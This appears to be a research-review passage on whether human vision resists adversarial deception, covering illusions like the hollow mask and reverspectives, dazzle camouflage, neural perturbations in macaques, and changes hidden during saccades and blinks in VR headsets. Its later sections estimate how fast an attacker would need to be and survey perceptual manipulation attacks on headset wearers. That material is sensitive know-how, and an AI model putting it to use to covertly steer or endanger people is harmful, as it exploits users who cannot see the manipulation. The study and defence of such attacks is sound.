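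A general preference for convex shapes and familiarity with faces probably both contribute to the hollow-face illusion. In *The hollow-face illusion*, Hill and Johnston (2007) conclude from six experiments that the preference causes the illusion, and that familiar orientation, shading and colouring make it much stronger. The preference also applies to things other than masks. In *Perceived depth reversals of images on a concave screen*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed various pictures of convex objects on a screen that curved inwards, and viewers could see them as bulging outwards despite using both eyes.

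Researchers measure the illusion's strength by the distance at which it ends. Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, had people walk slowly towards a mask 45.5 centimetres tall, or back away from it, until it flipped between looking hollow and solid. All 20 participants in the main experiment saw the illusion. In a further experiment with 12 people, the average distance at which the mask flipped, across three kinds of eyewear, was 1.47 metres with two eyes and 1.17 metres with one. Glasses with tiny holes, which keep everything in focus and so remove blur as a clue to depth, shortened the distance to 1.07 metres.

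These distances are much shorter than the limits of stereo vision would suggest. If the mask is 10 centimetres deep, its disparity at 1.47 metres is about 10 arcminutes, or 15 times the clinical threshold. A person at that threshold should be able to tell from almost 6 metres away that the mask is hollow. Between 1.5 and 6 metres, the eyes can detect the disparity, but the brain overrides it. Estimates based only on what the eyes can detect therefore overstate how well people resist false depth.

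The false depth can also influence eye movements. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, asked people to look at the tip of the nose of a virtual mask. When the mask was hollow, their eyes turned inwards or outwards to match the nose's apparent depth instead of its real depth, but only about half as far as for a normal face, and somewhat later.

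### Why parallax can support the wrong shape

Walking past a hollow mask does not correct the illusion, because a wrong assumption about depth changes the meaning of the parallax. Suppose the mask is at distance *D*, the tip of the nose is a depth *d* behind the rim, and the viewer moves to the right by *s*. The nose is further away than the rim, so it shifts to the right relative to the rim by an angle of about

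*s* × *d* / *D*²

On a solid face, the nose would be nearer than the rim and would shift by the same amount to the left. Someone who sees the face as solid therefore has to explain a difference of 2*sd* / *D*². They can do so if the face is turning. A turn through an angle *θ* carries the nose sideways by *dθ*, which shifts its image by *dθ* / *D*. Setting the two equal gives

*θ* = 2*s* / *D*

A viewer 2 metres away who moves 20 centimetres to the right should see the face turn to the right by about 11°, twice as far as it would need to turn to keep facing them. Rogers and Hughes derive the same factor of two, and viewers do report that the face turns to follow them. The depth also looks greater and more vivid when they move from side to side. Rogers and Hughes conclude that the visual system does not require objects to appear stationary while the viewer moves.

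Parallax is easiest to misread when the object looks small. According to *Optic Flow*, the image of an object less than 5° across contains too little perspective to show which way it is turning. Koessler and Hill's mask is more than 5° tall when viewed from closer than about 5 metres. People still saw the illusion at under 2 metres, so small size can't be the whole explanation.

The illusion may also persist despite an obvious contradiction in the same scene. In Scientific American's *The Exorcist Illusion Will Make Your Head Spin*, the vision scientist Thomas Papathomas describes a rotating hollow mask whose face seems to turn the wrong way, while a ring attached to its nose turns the right way.

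But people who know about the illusion can use its false motion to detect it. Koessler and Hill told participants to move from side to side and check whether the face followed them, which would mean they were seeing the illusion. This let them judge the mask correctly even though it still looked solid.

### Paintings that turn with the viewer

In works he calls reverspectives, the artist Patrick Hughes paints scenes on pyramids and wedges that stick out towards the viewer. He puts the far end of a street, for instance, on the part nearest the viewer. From a distance the street seems to recede, and the whole scene appears to turn as the viewer walks past. Unlike the Ames room, these works deceive people who use both eyes and stand in many different places.

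Here too, sideways movement strengthens the illusion. *Further Empirical Evidence on Patrick Hughes' Reverspectives* (Galmonte, Murgia and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving in front of a painting makes the false depth more stable and can sometimes restore it when it starts to fail. Coming closer is the reliable way to end the illusion. *“Solid Hollows” and “Reverspectives”* (2026) concludes that perspective outweighs binocular disparity at distances beyond 50 to 100 centimetres.

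Hughes has also made a pair of hollow dice that look solid. Rogers and Hughes asked several dozen people at a conference to approach the dice from 3 to 4 metres away, and everyone saw them as solid at first.

| Object | Illusion ends, one eye | Illusion ends, two eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow mask, from Koessler and Hill | 1.17 m | 1.47 m |
| Hollow dice, from Rogers and Hughes | Usually under 0.5 m | 1 to 1.5 m |
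| Reverspectives, from *“Solid Hollows” and “Reverspectives”* | – | 0.5 to 1 m |

The objects differed in size and the researchers used different methods, so comparing the rows is not a fair way to rank the illusions. Rogers and Hughes compared a hollow face directly with the dice, and most people had to get closer to the face than to the dice before they saw the true shape.

The painted scene does not need to be realistic. Galmonte and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which reverspectives with simple grids of lines worked about as well as one with a detailed photograph. In their own experiment, 15 students walked towards painted pyramids from 7 metres away. The illusion was stronger when the grid was complete and its spacing suggested perspective, and when the light came from below. The researchers excluded anyone who did not see the illusion, so their results apply only to people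 who do.

In some paintings, Hughes combines normal and reversed perspective on one flat surface. Papathomas and Hughes describe a picture of bookcases in which the foreground bookcases seem to turn as the viewer walks past, while the background ones stay still. Some foreground and background bookcases are painted on the same flat panel, which therefore appears to tear apart. The brain seems to assign depth to each painted object separately, even when the result is physically impossible.

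This evidence counts against the idea that movement disrupts a deception more than it disrupts recognition. These objects lead the viewer to assume the wrong depth order, and the brain then interprets the changes between views to fit that mistake. They do not depend on a precise pattern of light at the eye.

### Seeing the wrong shape and acting on it

Researchers disagree about how far the mistake extends. Goodale, in *Fast Actions are Resistent to the Hollow-face Illusion*, reports that rapid movements aimed at a hollow mask resisted the illusion even though people still saw a solid face. He attributes this to partly separate brain pathways for conscious perception and for guiding movement. But *Hollow face illusion affects distance tasks* (2005) reports that the illusion did have an effect when people reached or estimated distances aloud. The speed of the action may explain the difference.

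*Experiential3D* goes further, arguing from tests in virtual reality that people do not see inverted depth in a hollow face at all. On this account, the eyes' depth signals remain correct, but the viewer makes an error of judgement.

The answer matters to an attacker who wants to change what someone does. A person who sees a false step might still put their foot in the right place, but someone deciding whether to use a doorway or follow a road has to rely on conscious judgement.

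### A still picture that eye movements set in motion

In the Rotating Snakes figure, static rings of coloured patches seem to rotate. The patches repeat around each ring in the order black, blue, white, yellow. One explanation is that the visual system responds to patches of different contrast at slightly different speeds, so each time the image on the retina changes suddenly, the signals from neighbouring patches arrive one after another, as they would if something were moving.

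In *Microsaccades and Blinks Trigger Illusory Rotation in the "Rotating Snakes" Illusion*, Otero-Millan, Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2012) recorded the eye movements of eight people as they looked at a dot for 30 seconds at a time. A disc of "snakes", 8° across, lay on each side of the dot. Participants held down a button when the discs looked still and released it when they seemed to rotate.

Microsaccades became more frequent before the discs seemed to start rotating and less frequent before they seemed to stop. The chance of a change to rotation after a microsaccade peaked at 106% higher than if the two had been unrelated. Larger microsaccades were more likely to precede rotation, and blinks also became more frequent before it. Slow eye drift showed no such link.

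A control experiment tested whether apparent rotation might cause the microsaccades, rather than the reverse. The researchers showed similar discs that actually rotated from time to time. Microsaccades became less frequent both when these discs started and when they stopped, so seeing rotation did not explain the earlier increase.

Two previous studies had attributed the illusion to slow eye drift. Otero-Millan and colleagues point out that those studies showed the figure for only a few seconds or less, and that its sudden appearance can itself start the illusion. In their data, the first period of rotation lasted about 4 seconds and later ones 1.5 seconds. They suggest that drift may change the illusion's strength without triggering it.

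Their experiment only shows that microsaccades and rotation occur together, but other work supports a causal link. They cite an experiment in which sudden jumps of the picture produced apparent rotation while small jitter did not. Kubota, Hayakawa and Ishikawa (2021), in *Dynamic perceptive compensation for the rotating snakes illusion with eye tracking*, weakened the illusion by adjusting the picture, which worked better when the system accounted for the viewer's eye movements. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) shows that a simple model of the brain's motion detectors predicts the illusion during both saccades and steady fixation, so eye movements may not be strictly necessary.

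Ordinary saccades, as well as rare microsaccades, can make the discs appear to rotate because they change the image suddenly. A glance that might have exposed the illusion can therefore renew it instead. However, participants saw rotation only 13% of the time on average, and one hardly saw it at all. The discs were also in their peripheral vision, and people who look straight at such a disc usually see it stop.

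### Ships painted for a distant observer

During the First World War, British and American authorities painted ships in bold geometric patterns known as dazzle camouflage. They expected submarine crews to see the ships, but hoped the crews would misjudge a ship's direction and speed and aim their torpedoes at the wrong place.

A submariner looking through a periscope is easy to deceive in one respect, because moving gives them almost no information about depth. If the near end of a ship is 70 metres closer than the far end, the binocular disparity at 1,000 metres is about 1 arcsecond. Moving the head sideways by a metre would produce a shift of 14 arcseconds, which is well below the threshold for parallax. A pattern painted on the ship therefore doesn't need to remain convincing as the viewer moves.

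Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested such patterns in 1919. Six observers looked through a periscope at model ships with 12 designs, many of which used false perspective, and set a dial to each ship's apparent direction. He reported errors of up to about 60°.

Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, found that these figures greatly overstate the effect of the paint. Blodgett made arithmetic mistakes, and his comparison with plain ships was unreliable. He also averaged the size of the errors, ignoring their direction. If one observer is wrong by 20° to the left and another by 20° to the right, that method gives an average error of 20°, although the paint has not biased their judgements either way.

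After removing 40 of the 288 results and running a new control experiment, Meese and Strong estimated that dazzle paint twisted a ship's apparent direction by only about 7°. They found a larger error, of about 19° to 23°, that did not depend on the dazzle pattern. Observers saw ships as travelling more nearly along the horizon than they really were. This error, which Meese and Strong call hysteresis, can add to the twist or counteract it, depending on the ship's direction.

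As a rough example, suppose a ship moves at 5 metres per second, at 45° to the line of sight, and a torpedo takes 50 seconds to reach it. The ship moves sideways by 250 × sin 45°, or about 177 metres. An error of 7° towards the horizon would make the crew aim about 20 metres too far ahead, which is not enough to miss a cargo ship 76 metres long. A hysteresis error of 21° alone would put the aim off by about 52 metres. Paint that adds 7° to that error raises the distance to 62 metres, but paint that subtracts 7° lowers it to 37 metres and makes the ship easier to hit.

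*Dazzle camouflage*, the 2024 report of an online experiment, likewise found that hysteresis typically cancelled the benefit of the twist. It also reports that people with sailing experience showed less hysteresis, so the paint worked better against them. Dazzle may have had other benefits, such as making judgements less consistent, but Meese and Strong note that nobody has studied these systematically.

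A striking pattern does not necessarily deceive people. The measured effect of the ships' paint was small, even on observers who had one distant view and little chance of another.

### Whether illusions count as adversarial examples

The Ames room and dazzle ships fit Elsayed and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example, because someone designed them to cause a mistake. Reverspectives do too if the viewer misjudges their shape, though people in a gallery usually know they are looking at a trick. A hollow mask also deceives people, but nobody designed it to, since it is the back of an ordinary mask.

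None of these objects and scenes is a small change to a natural scene. Hughes paints every visible surface, and Ames had to build a whole room, so their work doesn't show that a few stickers or a faint pattern could deceive someone who walks around an object. But the viewer is still wrong about the shape, however large the change, because a painted pyramid sticks out whatever is painted on it.

A weaker objection is that people found these illusions by insight, while attackers on networks use optimisation. Evolution improves camouflage by trial and error, because animals that predators overlook survive more often. Hughes improved his reverspectives in a similar way, judging them by eye. His first, *Sticking-out Room* (1964), produced only a weak illusion. Papathomas and Hughes explain that his later works are much stronger, partly because they include hollow spaces that people tend to see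 as solid objects. If slow searches like these can find deceptions that withstand movement without using the gradient of a brain, a more systematic search might find more.

More importantly, an attacker can choose a network's mistake more freely than a person's. An attack on a network can aim for almost any label, but the hollow mask works because people already tend to see convex shapes. Nothing in these experiments suggests that an attacker could make a moving viewer see the mask as an unrelated object. Famous illusions are also a biased sample, since people remember the ones that work. They show that some deceptions survive movement, but not how common these are.

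Researchers could try to reduce the flipping distance by starting with a plain hollow object, making small changes to its paint and keeping those that let people come closer before they see its true shape. Hill and Johnston found that natural face colouring strengthens the illusion, so paint alone can make a difference. A person would have to walk towards the object for each measurement, so this search would be far slower than an attack on a network, but it would directly optimise the deception against people who move.

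## When the display follows the viewer's eyes and head

Unlike a painting or a sticker, a gaze-contingent display can change whenever the viewer moves. If movement itself protects people, they should resist such a display as well as they resist a painted object. If it protects them only because the attacker doesn't know where they will look next, tracking their eyes and head should remove most of the protection.

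### Changing the activity of chosen neurons

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, came close to testing this on three macaques. They tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex by altering what the animals saw, while disturbing the neighbouring sites as little as possible. Each experiment took two days:

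1. Record how about ten sites respond to at least 10,000 photographs.
2. Overnight, fit a robustified network to the recordings and use it to compute perturbations for new photographs.
3. The next day, show the monkey the original and altered photographs, typically 40 times each and for 100 milliseconds at a time.

Let Δ be the list of changes in the sites' responses, and let *u* be the intended direction of change, scaled to a length of 1. With *n* sites, the intended effect and the side effect are

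intended effect = Δ · *u*

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · *u*)*u*‖ / √(*n* − 1)

If the target is the first of three sites and their responses change by 3, 1 and −1, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1. These changes are measured in standard deviations of a site's normal responses to photographs. A site's normal range covers about four standard deviations.

Across four experiments, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effect. The network had predicted an even larger advantage.

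Before testing the monkeys, the researchers used the network to check whether one fixed perturbation could work on every photograph. They computed perturbations for 50 photographs and penalized differences between the perturbations. As they increased the penalty, the predicted effect fell to roughly zero. When each photograph could have its own perturbation, the network predicted effects of 2.5 to 8 standard deviations. The researchers tested only image-specific perturbations on the monkeys, so the failure of fixed ones remains a prediction.

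If this prediction is right, an attacker who can respond to each new view has an advantage. A fixed pattern on a single object might still work, because successive views of one object have much more in common than 50 unrelated photographs do. The network also had to keep side effects small, which isn't necessary for an attacker who only wants to cause a mistake.

To imitate a series of glances, the researchers then photographed 12 scenes with a phone and cut eight separate crops from each, spaced like the fixations of someone looking around. Each crop had its own perturbation and appeared for about 180 milliseconds, with a gap of 20 milliseconds before the next. The average effect was 2.9 standard deviations, not significantly different from the 3.2 in the ordinary laboratory mode, where unrelated photographs appeared in random order. Rapid changes of view therefore did little to protect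 the neurons when the attacker had prepared a perturbation for every view.

However, the monkeys held their gaze still, and the system stopped a trial if their eyes strayed by more than a few degrees. The images changed as they would after a saccade, but without the suppression of vision or the brain signals that accompany a real one. The researchers also chose the crops in advance and always showed them in the same order, so they never had to predict where the animal would look.

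They did not measure behaviour either. The perturbations looked nearly invisible to them, and they suggest that many different states of these neurons may correspond to much the same perception. An attacker might then push the neurons' activity well outside its normal range without changing what the animal thinks it sees. The experiment shows control over neurons across a series of views, but it does not show that the animal was deceived.

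### How fast the attacker would have to be

Gaziv and colleagues expect the method to work in natural viewing if the system receives each coming image early enough to compute a perturbation for it. This would be difficult, because their 2023 perturbations took up to 5 minutes per batch of 100, or about 3 seconds each. A fixation lasts 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the viewer's eyes would move 10 to 15 times before the perturbation was ready.

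This is only a rough guide. A processor handles the pictures in a batch partly in parallel, so one picture alone could take anywhere from 3 seconds to nearly 5 minutes. The method used 200 to 2,000 steps, depending on the perturbation budget, and each step depended on the result of the one before. Completing 2,000 steps in a quarter of a second would leave 0.125 milliseconds for each. The perturbations for the monkeys typically took 5,000 steps. However, 5 minutes was an upper limit, and the researchers had no need to hurry.

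The attacker can't use the whole fixation, because people start to recognise a picture well before the fixation ends. In the cat-or-dog experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds. Sun, Patney and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Reality Infinite Walking* (2018), put the delay between an eye movement and the headset's response at around 35 milliseconds. If the altered picture has to appear within 63 milliseconds of the start of a fixation, that leaves about 28 milliseconds for the computation. At 3 seconds per picture, the 2023 method is then about 100 times too slow.

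Predicting gaze would give the attacker more time. Sun and colleagues note that software can often predict where a saccade will land while the eye is still moving. If it does so 25 milliseconds before the eye lands, the time for computation nearly doubles.

Training a network in advance to produce a perturbation in one pass, instead of improving it step by step, could make a bigger difference. If 2,000 steps for a batch of 100 pictures take 5 minutes, each step takes 150 milliseconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per picture if the work divides evenly. A single pass that takes about as long as one step might therefore be fast enough, though its perturbations could be weaker.

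An attacker who supplies the picture can also prepare versions of it beforehand, one for each place the viewer might look. A still picture 14° across contains 196 squares of 1° by 1°. At 3 seconds per version, preparing one for each square would take just under 10 minutes. If the viewer's head could also be in any of ten positions along each of three directions, the attacker would need 196,000 versions and almost a week of computation. Most of the content in a live view of a street is unknown until it appears, so the time limit protects people in unfamiliar surroundings much more than people looking at a picture that the attacker has prepared.

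Prepared pictures would also allow a direct test on people. One group would see the version that matched their current gaze. The other would see the same sequence of versions, replayed from someone else's eye movements, so both groups would see the same number of changes. The first group should make more mistakes if the attacker's main obstacle is not knowing where people look, but the two groups should do about equally well if the obstacle is movement itself.

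### A room that grows around the viewer

Updating a picture between glances would be of little use if people noticed the changes. In 2006, Glennerster, Tcheang and colleagues found that people could miss a very large change. Participants wearing a virtual-reality headset walked through a room that expanded or contracted around them. *Stereo and motion parallax cues in human 3D vision* reports that they did not notice, even though stereo vision and motion parallax gave them correct information, and that they badly misjudged the sizes of objects. A news account, *Humans ignore motion and other cues* (2006), compares the change to everything around a person moving further away at once.

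In a later version of such a room, described in *Combining cues to judge distance and direction*, the system enlarges the whole room, including the bricks and floor tiles, about the point midway between the viewer's eyes. From that point, the room looks identical before and after the change. Ames used similar geometry for his distorted room, but a headset can recalculate the room as the viewer walks.

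The two eyes and the viewer's own movement still reveal the change. If the room becomes *k* times as large, the disparity between two points at distances *d* and *d* + Δ*d* becomes

*I* × *k*Δ*d* / (*kd*)² = (1/*k*) × *I*Δ*d* / *d*²

where *I* is the distance between the eyes. Motion parallax shrinks by the same factor. In *A Demonstration of ‘Broken’ Visual Space*, a related experiment, the room changed size by a factor of four. Disparity and parallax would then fall to a quarter of their previous values. To believe that the room had stayed the same, a person with eyes 65 millimetres apart would have to treat them as only about 16 millimetres apart, and each step as a quarter of its real length.

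Glennerster and colleagues concluded that people would rather revise these estimates than accept that the room had changed size. Here the display did not have to hide the evidence of the change, because the viewer's brain discounted it, much as it discounts evidence that a mask is hollow.

Distance limits the expanding-room result. According to *Does vision extract absolute distance from vergence?*, objects in the experiments were between 75 centimetres and 3 metres away, and Glennerster and colleagues themselves concluded that disparity and parallax matter more at close range. The change also affected everything in view, so viewers had no unchanged object for comparison. An attacker could use this method to make someone misjudge sizes and distances, but not mistake one object for another.

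### Changes hidden by saccades and blinks

A display can also change the image during moments when people see poorly. Sun and colleagues developed such a method for redirected walking, a technique that lets people explore a large virtual space in a small real room. The system turns the virtual scene slightly, and people change direction to compensate without realising it.

Their headset tracked gaze direction and treated any eye movement faster than 180° per second as a saccade. In a pilot study with six people, nobody detected rotations slower than 12.6° per second (0.14° per frame at 90 frames per second) during saccades. A saccade that stays above 180° per second for 50 milliseconds would therefore hide a rotation of about 0.6°.

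In the first of two experiments, nine people searched for balls in a virtual room 3.1 metres across while the system tried to keep them within a real area 2 metres across. The small turns made during saccades added up to 164° on average over 80 seconds. None of these nine, nor the nine in the second experiment, reported noticing the camera being moved. But they were busy searching, and in the first experiment the researchers didn't ask about it until after all the trials.

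Sun and colleagues also tried to provoke extra saccades with flickering spots. In the second experiment, the total hidden turn was 167° when both the target objects and other parts of the picture flickered, compared with 145° when only the other parts did. A display may therefore be able to cause some of the eye movements it uses.

*In the Blink of an Eye* (Langbehn, Steinicke and colleagues, 2018) measured how far a viewpoint can turn or move during a blink before people can tell the direction of the change. Blinks last 100 to 400 milliseconds and occur about 10 to 20 times a minute. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants stood still and blinked on purpose. Once their eyes had been closed for 300 milliseconds, the system turned or moved their viewpoint, and they then said in which direction it had changed. The threshold was the change at which they were right 75% of the time,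 allowing for a slight bias towards one answer.

| Change during a blink | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Turning left or right | 5.3° |
| Tilting up or down | 2.1° |
| Tilting sideways | 3.5° |
| Moving up or down | 4 cm |
| Moving left or right | 4.5 cm |
| Moving forwards or backwards | 8.7 cm |

At 15 blinks a minute, turns of 5° would add up to 75° a minute. But people can sometimes detect changes of this size. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, so people who saw the direction of the change half the time and guessed otherwise would score 75%. The participants knew a change was coming, and most chose a point in the room to compare before and after. People who suspect nothing would probably miss larger changes. However, natural blinks are often too short for a system that waits 300 milliseconds.

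Langbehn and colleagues cite Bolte and Lappe, who found that saccades could hide turns of up to 5° and forward movements of up to 50 centimetres. Langbehn and colleagues argue that this requires an eye tracker that takes about 2,000 readings per second, because the system has to detect the saccade and display a new picture before it ends. Sun and colleagues managed with 250 readings per second, though their turns were much smaller. Suppression also continues briefly after a saccade, which gives the system some extra time.

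These results weaken one argument for active sensing, which is that people can expose a deception by comparing successive glances. The saccade between two glances can hide a change in the scene, so an attacker might be able to replace one perturbation with another during a saccade without the viewer noticing. However, the experiments measured how well people detect a shift of the whole scene, and a change in a single object's appearance may be easier or harder to spot.

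### Demonstrated attacks and forecasts

Security researchers have begun to study the deliberate misuse of such methods. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Khamis and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who tricks someone into installing a malicious app. The app can read the headset's sensor data, including the wearer's movements and the boundaries of the safe area. It could then steer the wearer into a wall, or get them to sit on a virtual chair where there is no real one.

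Much of this work is a forecast from two workshops, in which eight researchers and designers imagined attacks using technology 10 to 20 years in the future, with full-body tracking and manipulations nobody can perceive. Tseng and colleagues also adapted published techniques to build two applications, one that redirects a person's reach and one that makes virtual objects feel heavy. These applications show that someone can use existing methods to cause harm, but not how often people would be hurt. The researchers also cite an earlier attack that altered the safety boundaries shown in a commercial headset and could direct a wearer to a chosen place without their knowledge.

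In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023), Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested attacks on 21 people, who sat at a computer wearing a headset that showed them the real room through a camera. The participants thought the experiment was about how a headset affects performance. Their tasks measured reaction speed, sustained attention and focus. They completed a round without virtual content before the researchers added misleading sights or sounds.

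The attacks disrupted performance and produced the reactions the researchers intended. Some participants also slowed down when they were not being attacked, and participants' own defensive strategies sometimes backfired. But the study compared the attacks with having no virtual content, so adding even harmless content might have caused part of the disruption. The attacks also relied on distraction and false signals, which are much cruder than perturbations matched to each glance.

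More recent headset software can change how real objects look as the wearer moves. *ShadAR* (Mei, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows spoken requests, such as blurring everything except a screen. In another example, it enlarges a stop sign. A language model writes a short program that changes the colours of the camera picture, and another network finds the relevant objects. Writing and installing the program took about 33 seconds on average. The program then ran at 44 frames per second, or about 23 milliseconds per frame.

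The wearers asked for these changes, so *ShadAR* demonstrates the technical ability to make them, not a covert attack. It also shows why an attacker with that ability might not need adversarial perturbations. Someone who controls the picture can cover a stop sign without finding a subtle pattern that makes people misread it. The wearer would be wrong about the street but would have correctly seen what the headset displayed, so a successful attack would reveal little about how easily perturbations deceive human vision.

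Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, predicts that companies or governments could use AI to insert persuasive content into people's surroundings. One example is a virtual passer-by, visible only to a likely customer, whose shirt advertises a nearby bar. Rosenberg proposes requiring virtual advertisements to look different from real things, for example by glowing. Rosenberg extrapolates from current technology and does not measure how many people would be fooled.

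### Taking the headset off

People who distrust what a headset shows them can take it off, touch the objects around them or ask someone else what they see. These checks are powerful because the attacker controls only what the display shows. Taking off the headset is also a form of active sensing, and it removes the attacker's access to the person's eyes.

It is hard to know when to check. Nobody in the saccade experiments reported anything that would have given them a reason to. Routine checks can easily miss a short attack: someone who briefly lifts the headset every 10 minutes has less than a 1% chance of catching a false image that lasts 5 seconds. If the false image hides a step, the person may fall before checking.

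The feel of a virtual object is hard to fake when there is nothing solid to touch. Rosenberg notes that a table stops seeming real as soon as a person's leg passes through it. He also reports earlier research in which a delay of 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could make virtual objects less convincing. In *A Demonstration of ‘Broken’ Visual Space*, the floor of the small virtual room was at about waist height, so a participant who reached down would have felt only air. But touch is less reliable for judging position. Tseng and colleagues describe systems that shift the image of a person's arm so that the person sees a virtual object in one place while reaching for a real one in another.

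Asking other people what they see works best when they see something different. This would easily expose the personalised content that Rosenberg predicts, because two people standing side by side would disagree about what was there. If an attacker shows the same false object in both headsets, the wearers will agree, and they would need to ask someone without a headset.
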